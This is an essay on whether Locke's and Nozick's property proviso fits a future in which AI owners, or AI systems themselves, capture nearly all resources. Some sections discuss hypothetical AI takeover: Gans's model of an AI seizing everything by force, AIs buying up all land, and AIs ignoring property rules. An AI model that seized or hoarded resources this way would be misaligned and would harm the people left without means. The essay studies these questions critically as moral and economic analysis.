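# Does the Lockean proviso fit near-total capture of resources by advanced AI?

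## The proviso and the case it is asked to judge

The Lockean proviso is a condition on how people may come to own things that nobody owned before. It comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), which holds that a person may take something out of the common stock and keep it as long as he leaves "enough, and as good" for everyone else. Philosophers have mostly argued over that phrase with land, water and minerals in mind. With advanced AI, the holdings in question could be much larger. If machines come to do all the work, one firm, owner or AI system might end up controlling almost all natural resources and productive capital. This is near-total capture, and the people with no share in the holdings are the outsiders. Whether the proviso fits this case depends on what exactly the rule is and on how the owner came by the holdings.

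### Locke's argument

Locke believed that God gave the earth to mankind in common, so in chapter V of the *Second Treatise* he had to explain how any one person could come to own a piece of it. Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, the leading natural-law writers, thought private property arose by agreement, spoken or tacit. Locke thought it could arise without agreement. If a man had needed the consent of all mankind before he ate, he wrote in §28, he would have starved in the middle of plenty.

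In §27, Locke explains ownership through labour. Each person owns himself, and therefore owns his work. When he picks an apple or ploughs a field, he mixes his work with the thing, so anyone who then takes the thing also takes his work. The thing therefore becomes his, "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common" for everyone else. This is appropriation, which means making an unowned or commonly held thing one's own without asking the others. Locke also limited waste by allowing a person to take only as much as he can use before it spoils.

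He relied on two facts about the world. One is plenty. In §33 he compares enclosing land to taking a long drink from a river, which injures nobody when a whole river of the same water remains. The other is that each of the many takers can use only a little. No man's labour could subdue everything, Locke wrote in §36, and no man could consume more than a small part of it. A family that planted vacant land in the interior of America would end up with a modest holding and would harm no one by it. (The people already living there might have disagreed.)

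Locke knew that holdings had grown since those early days. Gold does not rot, so money let people own far more than they could use and still obey his rule against waste. He also argued, in §37, that a farmer who encloses ten acres in effect gives ninety acres to mankind, because tilled land yields so much more than wild land. The owner of a very productive fleet of robots could make the same argument and claim an even larger gain.

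Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant the proviso as a limit on taking. *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property* (Layman 2015) sets out the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's case against the usual reading that he did. "P, at least where Q" most naturally means "if Q, then P", so leaving enough for others is a sufficient condition of ownership but not a necessary one, and a taker may still have a right where too little remains. Waste is then the only limit on taking, though people in desperate need may use what others own in order to survive. Section 31 also supports Waldron's view. Locke asks there whether anyone may "ingross as much as he will", and he answers with the rule on waste rather than the proviso he stated four paragraphs earlier. A strict duty to leave enough could also oblige someone in a famine to give up his own survival, which Locke elsewhere puts first.

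Layman finds all this compelling but notes that it has persuaded few people. John Simmons, John Marshall and Eric Mack, among others, keep the traditional reading. That reading has some support, since Locke said the early age of abundance left no room for quarrel, which suggests that scarcity does. And if God gave the world to everyone, something must be wrong when some people's property shuts the rest out. Layman's own solution is that large holdings violate nobody's property rights but put the poor under the arbitrary power of the rich, even where the poor eat better than before.

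If the clause is only a sufficient condition, showing that an AI company has left outsiders too little does not count against its title. Waldron's reading seems to fit the grammar better. But the proviso that modern philosophers argue about owes as much to Robert Nozick as to Locke, and Nozick stated it as a necessary condition.

### Nozick's restatement

The American libertarian Robert Nozick needed an account of how property could begin justly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he took the point of Locke's clause to be that an appropriation must not worsen the situation of others. An appropriation always changes their situation, since they are no longer free to use the thing. But if someone takes a grain of sand from Coney Island, plenty of sand remains, and his use of it might even benefit others enough to make up for the loss.

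He then considered an argument that, if sound, would rule out property altogether. Suppose Z is the first person to find no unowned land left. Y, who took the last piece, left Z worse off and so broke the rule. But then X, who took the piece before that, left Y with nothing he could permissibly take, so X broke it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier claimant, back to A, the first person to claim a permanent right to anything.

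Nozick replied that an appropriation can make people worse off in two ways. They may lose the chance to appropriate something themselves, or they may lose the free use of something they had been using without owning. A stringent proviso rules out both losses, unless something else makes up for the lost chance. A weaker proviso rules out only the loss of free use. Under the weaker version, the chain from Z to A need not start. Z cannot have a field of his own, but Y has not wronged him if Z can still graze his animals on common ground as before.

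Nozick adopted a version of the weaker proviso and softened it further. Someone whose taking would violate it may still go ahead if he compensates others for what they can no longer use, so that they end up no worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, each person's net welfare matters, not how much material is left to take. This is far from Locke's wording. Outsiders could find every acre and mineral deposit taken and still have no complaint, as long as the other effects of the taking kept them above the baseline, which is the situation their actual one is compared with. Nozick admitted that he had not worked out where the baseline lies.

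Nozick extended the proviso from first taking to later purchases. Under it, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge what he likes, but a medical researcher who makes a new drug out of common chemicals may. Nozick expected the proviso almost never to come into effect, because the more of a scarce substance one buyer collects, the more expensive the rest becomes, and the harder it is to get it all. This argument is fair for water or copper, but much weaker for a fortune that grows by building new machines, because nobody has to buy out the remaining sellers of a fixed supply.

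### How ownership could concentrate

The fullest account of such a fortune is the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). It starts from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth keeps concentrating unless taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

At present, capital needs workers. For example, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less, while workers earn more because they have more tools to use. Trammell and Patel describe a desert where a small group owns all the oases. Any one owner gains by digging a new well, but if they all dig, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before. This kind of effect has helped keep capital's share of income in rich countries between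 about 20 and 40 percent.

Full automation would remove the limit that human labour places on the usefulness of additional robots. Full automation here means that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. Robots would then stay useful however many there were, and the share of all income going to their owners would rise towards 100%. People might still work, perhaps even for high wages, but the share of income paid as wages would shrink towards zero.

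From then on nearly everything depends on who owns the capital, and ownership starts out very unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and inexpensive homes don't contribute to robot production. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after the transition, Trammell and Patel would expect the Gini for income to settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

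But they do not expect equal saving or equal returns. The rich save a larger share of their income and can make private investments that are closed to small savers. Even modest differences in saving and returns produce a large gap over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that two owners start with equal fortunes. One earns 20 percent a year and reinvests nine tenths of it, while the other earns 15 percent and reinvests half, so their fortunes grow at 18 and 7.5 percent a year. After fifty years the first fortune is about a hundred times as large as the second, and wages do not rise to narrow the gap.

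Inheritance then makes the result last. In the past, heirs squandered family fortunes, and other people built new ones by working or founding companies. Once AI founds the companies, a family that loses its capital has almost no way to earn it back, and a well-drafted trust can stop heirs from spending the fortune. Trammell and Patel therefore conclude that "approximately everything" will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition or to their heirs, and within that group to those who save most and invest for the long run. They think a steeply progressive global tax on capital is close to the only way to prevent this.

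Strictly, the argument leads to a small class of owners rather than a single one. But Trammell and Patel add that if larger investors earn higher returns, ownership tends in the limit towards complete concentration, even with a flat consumption tax whose proceeds everyone shares. The difference between one owner and a thousand may not matter much to an outsider, although a thousand might compete with each other.

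The forecast also assumes that property rights survive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists this as a premise that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, along with the premise that humans go on holding most of the capital. He writes that the conclusion is basic math if the premises are granted, but he does not believe them. The analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, likewise finds it odd that AI would become so capable and yet remain under human control and under property law as people understood it in 2025. These are strong objections to the forecast, but they matter less for the moral question, because whether an owner is entitled to almost everything is only worth asking if property titles still count for something.

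### Three versions of the case

Trammell and Patel do not discuss Locke. The result of applying his proviso to their forecast may depend on who the owner is and what the owner holds.

Their own version has human owners, who are the founders of AI firms, the early investors and the heirs of both. Most of what these people own is produced capital, meaning productive things people have made, such as chips, data centres, robots and trained models. They got it by building, investing, buying and inheriting. Natural resources, which nobody made, play a small part at first. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at around 5 percent and think it may stay low for a long time, though it would presumably climb towards 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the world. Locke wrote his proviso for people who take from nature, so it is not obvious how far it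 applies to these owners.

In another version, the AI systems hold the resources themselves. Mowshowitz argues that the best returns would go to AIs that had been told, directly or indirectly, to earn them. If the law let AIs own capital, they would therefore end up with all of it, even if human property rights were still respected. A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay reached much the same conclusion, arguing that new forms of capital would appear quickly and AIs would understand them sooner than people, so the human share would fall to roughly zero. The heirs of today's billionaires would then be left out along with everyone else. Locke's taker is a person who owns his own labour, and it is unclear whether an AI system could be such a person.

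The last version concerns first claims in space. Patel, introducing the essay, wrote of the descendants of today's AI investors "controlling all the galaxies", and he and Trammell expect that capital may one day operate in outer space, beyond any country's jurisdiction. This comes closest to the situation Locke described, since nobody made the matter there and somebody will reach it first. Nozick had already asked whether a private astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own that plot, the whole planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Resources in space are plentiful, as they were in Locke's account, but claims to them need not stay small, because self-copying machines could go on claiming matter long after any farmer would have run out of strength or appetite.

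To apply the proviso to any of these versions, we first have to establish which of the owner's holdings came from the unowned or common stock, and who took them. Then we have to establish whether the outsiders have enough relative to the right baseline. If the proviso gives no answer, or one that is hard to accept, we have to choose another rule.

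## Deciding what has been taken, and by whom

The proviso governs taking from nature, so the owner of a fleet of robots can answer any complaint by replying that he built the machines, or bought them from people who did, and so took nothing from the common stock. This "produced, not taken" defence may well succeed for a time, but how long depends on what the machines need from nature and what their owner goes on to buy.

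### Water holes and new drugs

Nozick lets a researcher with a new drug charge what he likes for it, but he doesn't let the owner of a desert's only water hole do the same, even though other people may die without the drug or the water. Whoever takes the only water hole deprives others of water they would otherwise have drunk. The researcher leaves others as able to get the drug's ingredients as they were before, and the drug would not exist without him. Nozick thinks someone else could even buy the researcher's entire stock without violating the proviso.

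Nozick's test is easy to apply to AI. An AI owner is like the researcher as long as other people can still get the land, energy and minerals they would need to build a rival system. Land, at least, is still cheap. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But good sites for power stations may run out much sooner than pasture. An owner who claimed so many of them that nobody else could build would look more like the owner of the water hole.

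Nozick's proviso also helps the defence because it does not count the loss a seller suffers when someone else takes materials, makes the same product and competes with him. A driver who loses his wages because robots drive for less has therefore lost nothing the proviso protects, though for many outsiders this could be the largest loss. Nozick's weaker proviso excludes such losses because it protects only the free use of things. The exclusion seems odd in a rule about leaving enough for others.

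Nozick also describes an intermediate case, in which someone finds a new substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease and takes the entire supply. At first he harms nobody, since no one else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that somebody would have, and Nozick suggests that the finder's right might shrink, for example through a limit on leaving the substance to his heirs. Nozick applies the same reasoning to patents. He thinks an inventor should not be able to stop people who invent the same thing independently, and a patent should last about as long as others would have needed to come up with the idea.

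This case probably fits AI better than the water hole or the drug. When several companies are working towards the same invention, the first to succeed may have brought it forward by only months or years, and on Nozick's reasoning its exclusive claim should last no longer than that. An asteroid is much like the substance in the remote place. The first machine to reach it may well deprive people a century later, even if nobody else could have got there that decade. A limit on bequests would also affect AI fortunes at the point where Trammell and Patel expect them to become permanent, but it would apply only to what the owner had found or invented, not to all the machines he had built since.

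### Buying the whole supply

An owner can acquire natural resources without being the first to claim them. He can build machines, sell what they make and spend the money on land and minerals. Nozick closes this way around the proviso by extending it to purchases. If one person may not appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, he may not appropriate some of it and buy the rest either. Nozick says that every title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso, meaning that the proviso still applies after a holding changes hands, and no one may add that holding to a collection that leaves others below the baseline.

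The proviso can be breached even if every original claim was sound and no seller did anything wrong. Nozick imagines a buyer who makes secret bids to all the owners of a substance at once, and each owner sells because he assumes he can easily buy more from the others. The breach comes from the combination of the original claims with everything that happened later. It can even happen without a purchase. If all the other water holes in the desert dry up, the owner of the last one may no longer charge what he likes, although he did not cause the drought.

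Nozick expected rising prices to stop almost any buyer before he got everything, but whether they would depends on how rich the buyer is compared with the supply. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income. A resource that pays a steady income sells for about that income divided by the interest rate, so at an interest rate of 5 percent, all the world's natural resources would cost roughly one year of world income. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates to be many times higher under full automation. At their illustrative rate of 100 percent, the same resources would cost about eighteen days of world income. Owners who expected their rents to grow would demand much more. Still, someone who received most of the world's income might be able to pay a price that no buyer could pay today.

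For now, the 5 percent estimate supports the owner's defence. If nearly all income comes from work and from things people have made, someone can become extremely rich while owning very little in natural resources. But the low share of income from natural resources does not prove that outsiders could do without them. Water is cheap because it is plentiful, but a person who owned all of it would earn a great deal from it.

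The defence gets weaker as the share rises towards the 100 percent that Trammell and Patel think likely at technological maturity, when there is little left to invent. Machines could then make more machines so easily that only the land, energy and matter they needed would still be scarce. The owner would still have made the robots, but almost all his income would be resource rent, which is income from owning a natural resource apart from any work or improvement. Even before then, it may be hard to tell how much of a fortune comes from natural resources and how much from what the owner made. Trammell and Patel note that a farm and its irrigation system sell at a single price, and the same would be true of a desert and the solar panels on it.

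An owner who held nearly all the produced capital probably would not breach Nozick's proviso if others could still get the materials to make their own. He might breach it if he used that capital to buy up the land and energy, however he had made his money.

### Machines as servants

Locke usually writes as though whoever does the work owns the result, but not all of his examples fit. In §28 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he counts "the grass my horse has bit; the turfs my servant has cut" as his property, along with ore he has dug himself. If an AI system is a tool, it is in the position of the horse or the servant, and whatever it digs up on an asteroid belongs to its owner. The horse is the closer comparison, since a servant can agree to work for wages.

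The economist John Quiggin thinks this passage exposes a serious problem in Locke's theory. If people acquire land by farming it, he asks, why have farm labourers mostly been landless? He answers that under slavery and serfdom, the people who owned the labourers got the land too. He adds that Locke's constitution for Carolina proposed a hereditary class of landless workers, "leetmen", bound to work for aristocratic landowners. The idea that property is a reward for a person's own work is harder to believe if people can also acquire it through someone else's work.

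The objection is somewhat weaker if the machine is only a tool, because then the owner has not robbed any labourer. But the passage creates another difficulty for AI. Horses and servants already extend Locke's limit on how much one man's labour can subdue, but someone has to feed them. An owner of self-copying machines might acquire a planet by giving one instruction, and it is hard to see how much of his labour he would have mixed with it.

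Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, makes a similar point about copyright. He compares someone who types a prompt into an image generator to a client who commissions an artist. Each supplies the idea but does not determine the final form. The user's labour might earn a right to the prompt or to later edits, but not to the whole picture. Elmahjub also asks whether the labour in the picture belongs to the user, the engineers, or the people whose work went into the training data. He would leave the raw output in the public domain. By analogy, minerals that a machine gathered with hardly any human work would remain in the common stock for anyone to take.

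The analogy is imperfect because Elmahjub relies on users being unable to predict or control exactly what an image generator will produce, whereas the exact path a robot digs matters little to a mine owner. Locke's master also did little more than commission the turfs. Someone who accepts the servant passage will probably accept that a robot's takings belong to its owner, but anyone who finds it a poor argument for the master's ownership has little reason to find it more convincing for a machine owner's.

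### AI systems as owners and claimants

If the AI instead acts for itself, it would have to meet three conditions to appropriate anything on Locke's terms: it would have to do something that counts as labour, own that labour, and be among those entitled to take from what is held in common.

An AI could probably meet Locke's labour condition. He counted gathering acorns and filling a pitcher at a fountain as labour, so almost any removal of a thing from nature will do. But a horse also removes grass from a field, and Locke gave the grass to the horse's owner. The labour must therefore be the labourer's own, which means that the AI would have to own itself. AI systems are currently the legal property of the companies that create them (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *AI Rights for Human Safety*). This doesn't settle the moral question, because Locke believed that people own themselves by nature,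 regardless of the law. He also believed that a maker has rights over what he makes, which he used mainly to explain God's authority over human beings. A company might claim the same authority over its models. Locke did not think that God's authority stopped people from owning themselves as against one another, so perhaps an AI could own itself as against everyone except its maker. That would give the AI little protection if its maker claimed its earnings.

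Locke writes in §25 of the *Second Treatise* that God gave the earth "to the Children of Men". Read literally, this excludes an AI from the common stock, however intelligent it is. Nozick doesn't mention a gift. In his version, things are unowned until somebody takes them, so whether an AI can come to own them depends on whether it is the kind of being that can have rights. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. Salib and Goldstein list consciousness, the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and having desires or goals as candidates. An AI could plausibly have goals without being conscious or able to feel pleasure or pain.

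If AI systems can have rights, they are presumably among the "others" for whom a taker must leave enough. This could make the rule unworkable. Salib and Goldstein, who do not discuss the proviso, warn that replicating an AI is as easy as copying and pasting, and that AI systems could quickly outnumber humans by orders of magnitude. If eight billion people had to share land equally with eighty billion copies, each person's portion would fall to one eleventh of what it had been. With enough copies, no one could take anything and still leave enough and as good. A company might even make copies to reduce everyone else's claims.

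Nozick's version copes better with copying because it compares each individual with their own baseline rather than dividing a stock of resources among claimants. A copy that exists only because someone had already taken the resources to run it has little basis to complain that the taking left it worse off. For those who prefer Locke's wording, a sensible rule might be that anyone who copies an AI must provide for the copies from their own holdings, much as we expect parents to provide for their children. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce in any case, but for reasons of human safety rather than fairness to other claimants.

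### The case for AI property rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, because they think this would make a war between humans and AIs less likely. Their argument is among the most detailed for letting AI systems own things, and it does not depend on labour or self-ownership. It also does not require an AI to be conscious, and corporations already have the same rights.

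Their argument starts from a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3,000 points, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking earns more whatever the other side does, so both attack. Contracts also let the two sides trade. Each trade earns each side only 3 points, but they can keep trading for as long as both survive, and after 1,667 rounds each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Peace then becomes stable, although mutual attack also remains stable if each side expects the other to attack.

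This works only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable even if AIs were better at everything, because an AI short of computing power would want to save it for its most valuable work. An AI short of energy would have no such reason to hire people, who need energy themselves, and might prefer to let them starve. Humans could also sell their natural resources, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this would keep the peace only until the resources had changed hands. AIs would then have captured nearly all resources by buying them.

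In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs with property of their own would hesitate to rob humans, even humans who did nothing but live off their investments, for fear of being robbed next. He sees secure property as a convention that people keep because they would all suffer if it broke down. The other 49 American states could strip Alaska of its roughly $1 trillion of wealth, but afterwards nobody's property would feel safe. Assadi concedes that a single AI that had overtaken everyone else would not have this fear. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which might produce such an AI, at 5 to 10 percent. Assadi has a commercial interest in the subject because he is chief of staff at Mechanize, which, according to Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, sells training environments to leading AI labs.

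Neither argument settles how much an AI may own. Assadi would let an AI that wants only paperclips work, invest and spend its money on paperclips. If it bought the whole world from willing sellers, nobody would have broken his convention. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. An AI could obey all these rules and still acquire nearly all the land on Earth. Both arguments also concern trade and the security of existing property, so they do not settle who may claim an asteroid that nobody owns yet.

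Nozick's historical shadow would at least put some limit on the purchases. But Salib and Goldstein, like Assadi, rely on AIs having a lot to lose if the system breaks down, and limiting what AIs may own would give them less to lose.

### Power and title

A sufficiently powerful AI might ignore rules of ownership. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) examines this possibility by borrowing a model of a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Force uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together. He adds an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources. The model then has only one equilibrium, in which the AI takes everything.

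Gans's main result is more reassuring. Suppose an AI built to make paperclips can become powerful only by creating a separate AI that specialises in gaining power. The new AI would be stronger than its creator and would take its creator's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI foresees this and does not create it. It must then get its resources through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that it cannot leave humans worse off. He admits the result would fail if an AI could make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals, which is hard to rule out. His conclusion about trade also seems too quick. Each seller may gain from his own sale while the sales together leave other people with nowhere to go, as they might with Nozick's secret bidder.

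Some writers doubt that any form of property would survive superintelligence. Lermen (2026), in *On owning galaxies*, blames a lack of imagination for the belief that people will one day exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. Mowshowitz asks why anyone should expect private property to be safe forever on that scale when it is not reliably safe on Earth, and notes that Trammell and Patel themselves want to tax wealth aggressively. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, considers a more pleasant way for property to lose its meaning, in which benevolent superintelligences level out human inequalities. He is not optimistic, because AI companies would first have to tell their systems to use their own moral judgement.

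These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligent AI would obey the proviso, but they do not show that an AI that ignored it would have a right to what it held. The strongest agent in Gans's jungle controls everything without owning it, because owning a thing means that others have a duty to leave it alone, and nobody in the jungle has any duties. If an AI seized people's farms and factories, ordinary rules against theft would be enough to explain what was wrong. The proviso matters when the taker has broken no other rule, and has claimed only unowned things and bought only from willing sellers. Nozick held that the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked castaway off it as a trespasser, and that would be true even if only the owner had a gun.

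## Deciding whether others are left enough

Locke could assume that takers would leave plenty behind, because there were many of them and each could use only a little. An owner who holds almost everything leaves others hardly any natural resources to claim, so he fails the proviso as Locke worded it. He might still satisfy a version that lets him compensate others for the loss, depending on what counts as compensation and how well off they ought to be.

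### One taker instead of many

Nozick's argument from Z back to A, which seemed to rule out all property, depends on many people each taking a little. If A took every field himself, then at some point he stopped leaving enough for others, and it hardly matters which field it was, because all the claims were his. Nor can someone who takes a million asteroids defend the last one by saying that it was only one and that plenty remained. Trammell and Patel forecast something closer to a few hundred owners dividing the holdings. In that case some of the puzzle comes back, since each owner can blame the others' claims for the shortage.

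The economist Anthony de Jasay, in an essay for Econlib, fully accepts the backward argument and concludes that every title is illegitimate by Locke's standard. He extends the point to things nobody has found yet, because each new gold mine makes the next one a little harder to find. His remedy is to drop the proviso. He asks why a person who takes an opportunity should owe anything to people who might have taken it but did not. The question is fair if those people had the same chance and ignored it, but much less fair if only one company had machines that could reach the resource, or if the people who missed out were not yet born.

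Even when one person is to blame, the outsiders still have nothing to take. The owner cannot offer them a second Earth, so he can keep his title only if he compensates them with something else. De Jasay doubts that this can be done well even on a small scale, and asks whether free cattle compensated reservation Indians for losing the buffalo hunt. Widerquist (2010) is more hopeful in *Lockean Theories of Property*, a survey of how philosophers have developed Locke's argument. He thinks compensation is the logical extension of the proviso in a world of billions of people, and he considers market opportunities, government services and cash as forms of it.

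### Can anyone pass the test?

Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, argues that the proviso lets practically nobody own natural resources. On his version, a person comes to own a thing only if the new claims, assuming everyone respects them, leave no one worse off than in the nearest possible world where the claimant did not exist. The same must hold if the owner later waives some of the claims and keeps the rest. A private fishpond may prevent overfishing and leave most people better off, but if even one person only wanted fish this month, that person is worse off, so nobody can own the pond.

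Spafford's argument depends mostly on the condition about waiving claims. In one example, an explorer claims a waterfall where a hiker would like to swim every day. The claim helps the hiker by keeping her out, because her sunscreen would spoil the only drinking water. But if the explorer lets her swim once and never again, she is left with spoiled water and no more swims, and would have been better off if the explorer had never existed. Almost any owner could harm someone by waiving and enforcing claims selectively like this, so almost every appropriation fails.

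This rule forbids near-total capture, but it also forbids claiming a vegetable garden, so it cannot explain why taking nearly everything would be worse. Requiring that an owner be unable to harm anyone also seems too strict. Still, the power that worries Spafford matters more as holdings grow. An owner of all the land and energy could decide who gets to farm, which is a much greater power than a waterfall owner's ability to spite a hiker.

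In *The Institution of Property*, Schmidtz argues that taking land out of the commons need not leave less for others. It reduces what people can still claim, but it usually increases what they can own, because owners improve things and sell them. The settlers who founded Jamestown in 1607 came early, yet they lived far worse than today's latecomers, who have to pay for everything. Leaving things in common can also destroy them. Fishermen in the Philippines and Tonga poured bleach on coral reefs to suffocate the fish, which killed the coral too. No single fisherman could save a reef for his children, because the next one would have bleached it. When people complain that appropriation does not leave enough, Schmidtz asks what they are comparing it to.

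The part of his reply about conservation has little force here, because overuse can't deplete sunlight and an asteroid won't deteriorate if left unclaimed. The part about production is stronger, since an owner of advanced AI would presumably produce an enormous amount. But those who came after the Jamestown settlers got their share of the wealth by trading, and most of them had only their work to trade. Makovi (2015), in *The "Self-Defeating Morality" of the Lockean Proviso*, adds that the gains take time, and that in the very short run the supply is fixed, so whatever one person takes, the others lose. Outsiders whose work nobody wants would have to get through that period with nothing to sell, and the period might not end.

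### Four baselines in one example

An invented example shows how much the baseline matters in deciding whether others are left enough. Suppose an economy of 1,000 people produces output worth 1,000,000 a year. One person owns the machines and nearly all the land, and receives 98 percent of the output. The other 999 earn wages of 20 each, down from 60 before automation. A decent life costs 30. If nobody owned anything and everyone lived by foraging, each person would have 2.

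The table shows what the owner would have to pay each year to bring all the outsiders up to each baseline. In the middle column, resource rent is 5 percent of output, in line with Trammell and Patel's estimate for today. In the last column, machines do all the work, wages are zero and all income is resource rent.

| Baseline | Wages of 20, rent 5% of output | No wages, rent 100% of output |
|---|---|---|
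| Life without property (2 each) | Nothing | 2 × 999 = 1,998, or 0.2% of output |
| Sufficiency (30 each) | 10 × 999 = 9,990, or 1.0% | 30 × 999 = 29,970, or 3.0% |
| Earlier incomes (60 each) | 40 × 999 = 39,960, or 4.0% | 60 × 999 = 59,940, or 6.0% |
| Equal shares of resource rent | 50 × 999 = 49,950, or 5.0% | 1,000 × 999 = 999,000, or 99.9% |

Nozick's baseline is roughly life without property. He concedes that this is "so low" compared with what a society with private property produces that the question of a breach arises only in a catastrophe or on a desert island. With wages of 20, the outsiders have lost two thirds of their income and cannot afford a decent life, but they have ten times what they would get by foraging, so by this standard the owner owes them nothing. The French socialist Charles Fourier thought that society owed people a guaranteed minimum because civilisation had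 taken away their freedom to gather, graze animals and hunt. Nozick replied that society would owe this only to people for whom civilisation was a net loss. In the last column the outsiders suffer a net loss, since they have no wages and nowhere to forage. Near-total capture can therefore breach even Nozick's proviso, but the owner could remedy the breach by giving the outsiders 0.2 percent of output.

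Widerquist raises three objections to a baseline this low. A proviso is supposed to protect everyone, so it is not enough for the average person to be better off than people were before farming. The comparison also counts everything civilisation has achieved as the doing of today's owners. And it leaves out what the outsiders might have done with the resources themselves, an objection he takes from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. This last objection seems the most serious for AI, because people shut out of land and energy have lost the chance to run machines of their own, which could be worth far more than foraging.

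In *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, Howard Nye (2020) applies a sufficiency proviso to workers displaced by AI. He imagines five people swimming from a shipwreck towards an island with plenty of coconuts. Bill happens to arrive first, claims the whole island, and lets the others ashore only if they agree to terrible conditions, such as becoming his slaves or giving up their organs. Nye thinks that even a libertarian should deny that Bill is entitled to do this. He proposes that people whose holdings go back to a first taking that did not leave others the means to escape destitution must provide those means if they can do so fairly easily. He concludes that the people who have gained most from AI must help workers whom it threatens with destitution, either by paying taxes or by giving workers more power.

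The swimmers will drown because Bill keeps them off the island. A displaced driver, however, may be poor because a machine undercut him, a loss that Nozick's proviso does not count. Nye avoids this difficulty by considering only where the holdings came from and whether they left others enough to escape destitution. A strict libertarian might object that Nye does not require the original taking to have caused the poverty. This objection weakens as ownership concentrates. A driver who loses his job today can look for another employer or rent some land, but if one owner held nearly everything, the driver would be in much the same position as the swimmers. An owner who could end destitution for 1.0 percent of output could also hardly claim that doing so was difficult.

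Earlier incomes are the hardest baseline to derive from Locke, because the outsiders' 60 came from other people's demand for their work, not from the common stock. This baseline is closer to how economists judge new technology, by whether it makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

The equal-share proviso entitles everyone to an equal share of the value of unimproved natural resources and lets people keep whatever they add by their own efforts. It has some support in Locke, who wrote that a person had no reason to complain if what was left for him to improve was as good as what others had already taken. In the middle column each person's share is 50, which raises an outsider's income to 70, more than he earned before automation. But if rent were only 0.5 percent of output, his share would be 5 and he would still fall short of a decent life. Equal shares may also work against the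 people they are meant to help. *Enough and as Good* (2018) presents a formal model in which, under assumptions its authors call plausible, a weaker proviso serves the goals of equal sharing better than equal sharing itself.

As the economy grows, the difference between the fixed baselines becomes negligible for the owner. If output rose a hundredfold while wages stayed at 20, sufficiency would cost 0.01 percent of output and earlier incomes 0.04 percent. But an outsider would have twice as much to live on under the more generous baseline, so the owner would have little reason to insist on the lower one. Equal shares would still cost 5 percent, because they grow with the economy. The serious disagreement is therefore over whether outsiders are entitled to a fixed minimum or to a share, and the amount at stake becomes enormous if nearly all income is resource rent.

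### Wages and cheap goods

A defender of the owner could object that wages in the example need not fall from 60 to 20, because labour's share of income can shrink while wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the labour share in the United States fell from 67.8 to 58.4 percent between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower it again but raise the average wage. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. More AI lowers labour's share when the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages as well only when the elasticity is above about 3.

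Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers an economy in which computers can do every kind of valuable work. Workers still earn something, because replacing them would take computing power that has other uses. But the cost of replacing them caps their wages while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, the move would increase total output, and a competitive economy would already have made it. On these assumptions, wages in the example could not fall to 20.

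Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI could expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that total income from wages and these resources would still rise, and that people own the resources just as they own their labour. But in near-total capture, the outsiders do not own them. His reassurance therefore holds only if people who want to leave the AI economy can get enough land and energy to live without it, which is close to Locke's original condition.

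Other forecasts are gloomier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's estimate of a 33 percent chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 67 percent chance that they do so within a century. Average pay can also be misleading. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that as the economy nears full automation, pay in the remaining jobs could hold steady or rise while total labour income shrinks because there are fewer jobs. That pay would not help outsiders without jobs.

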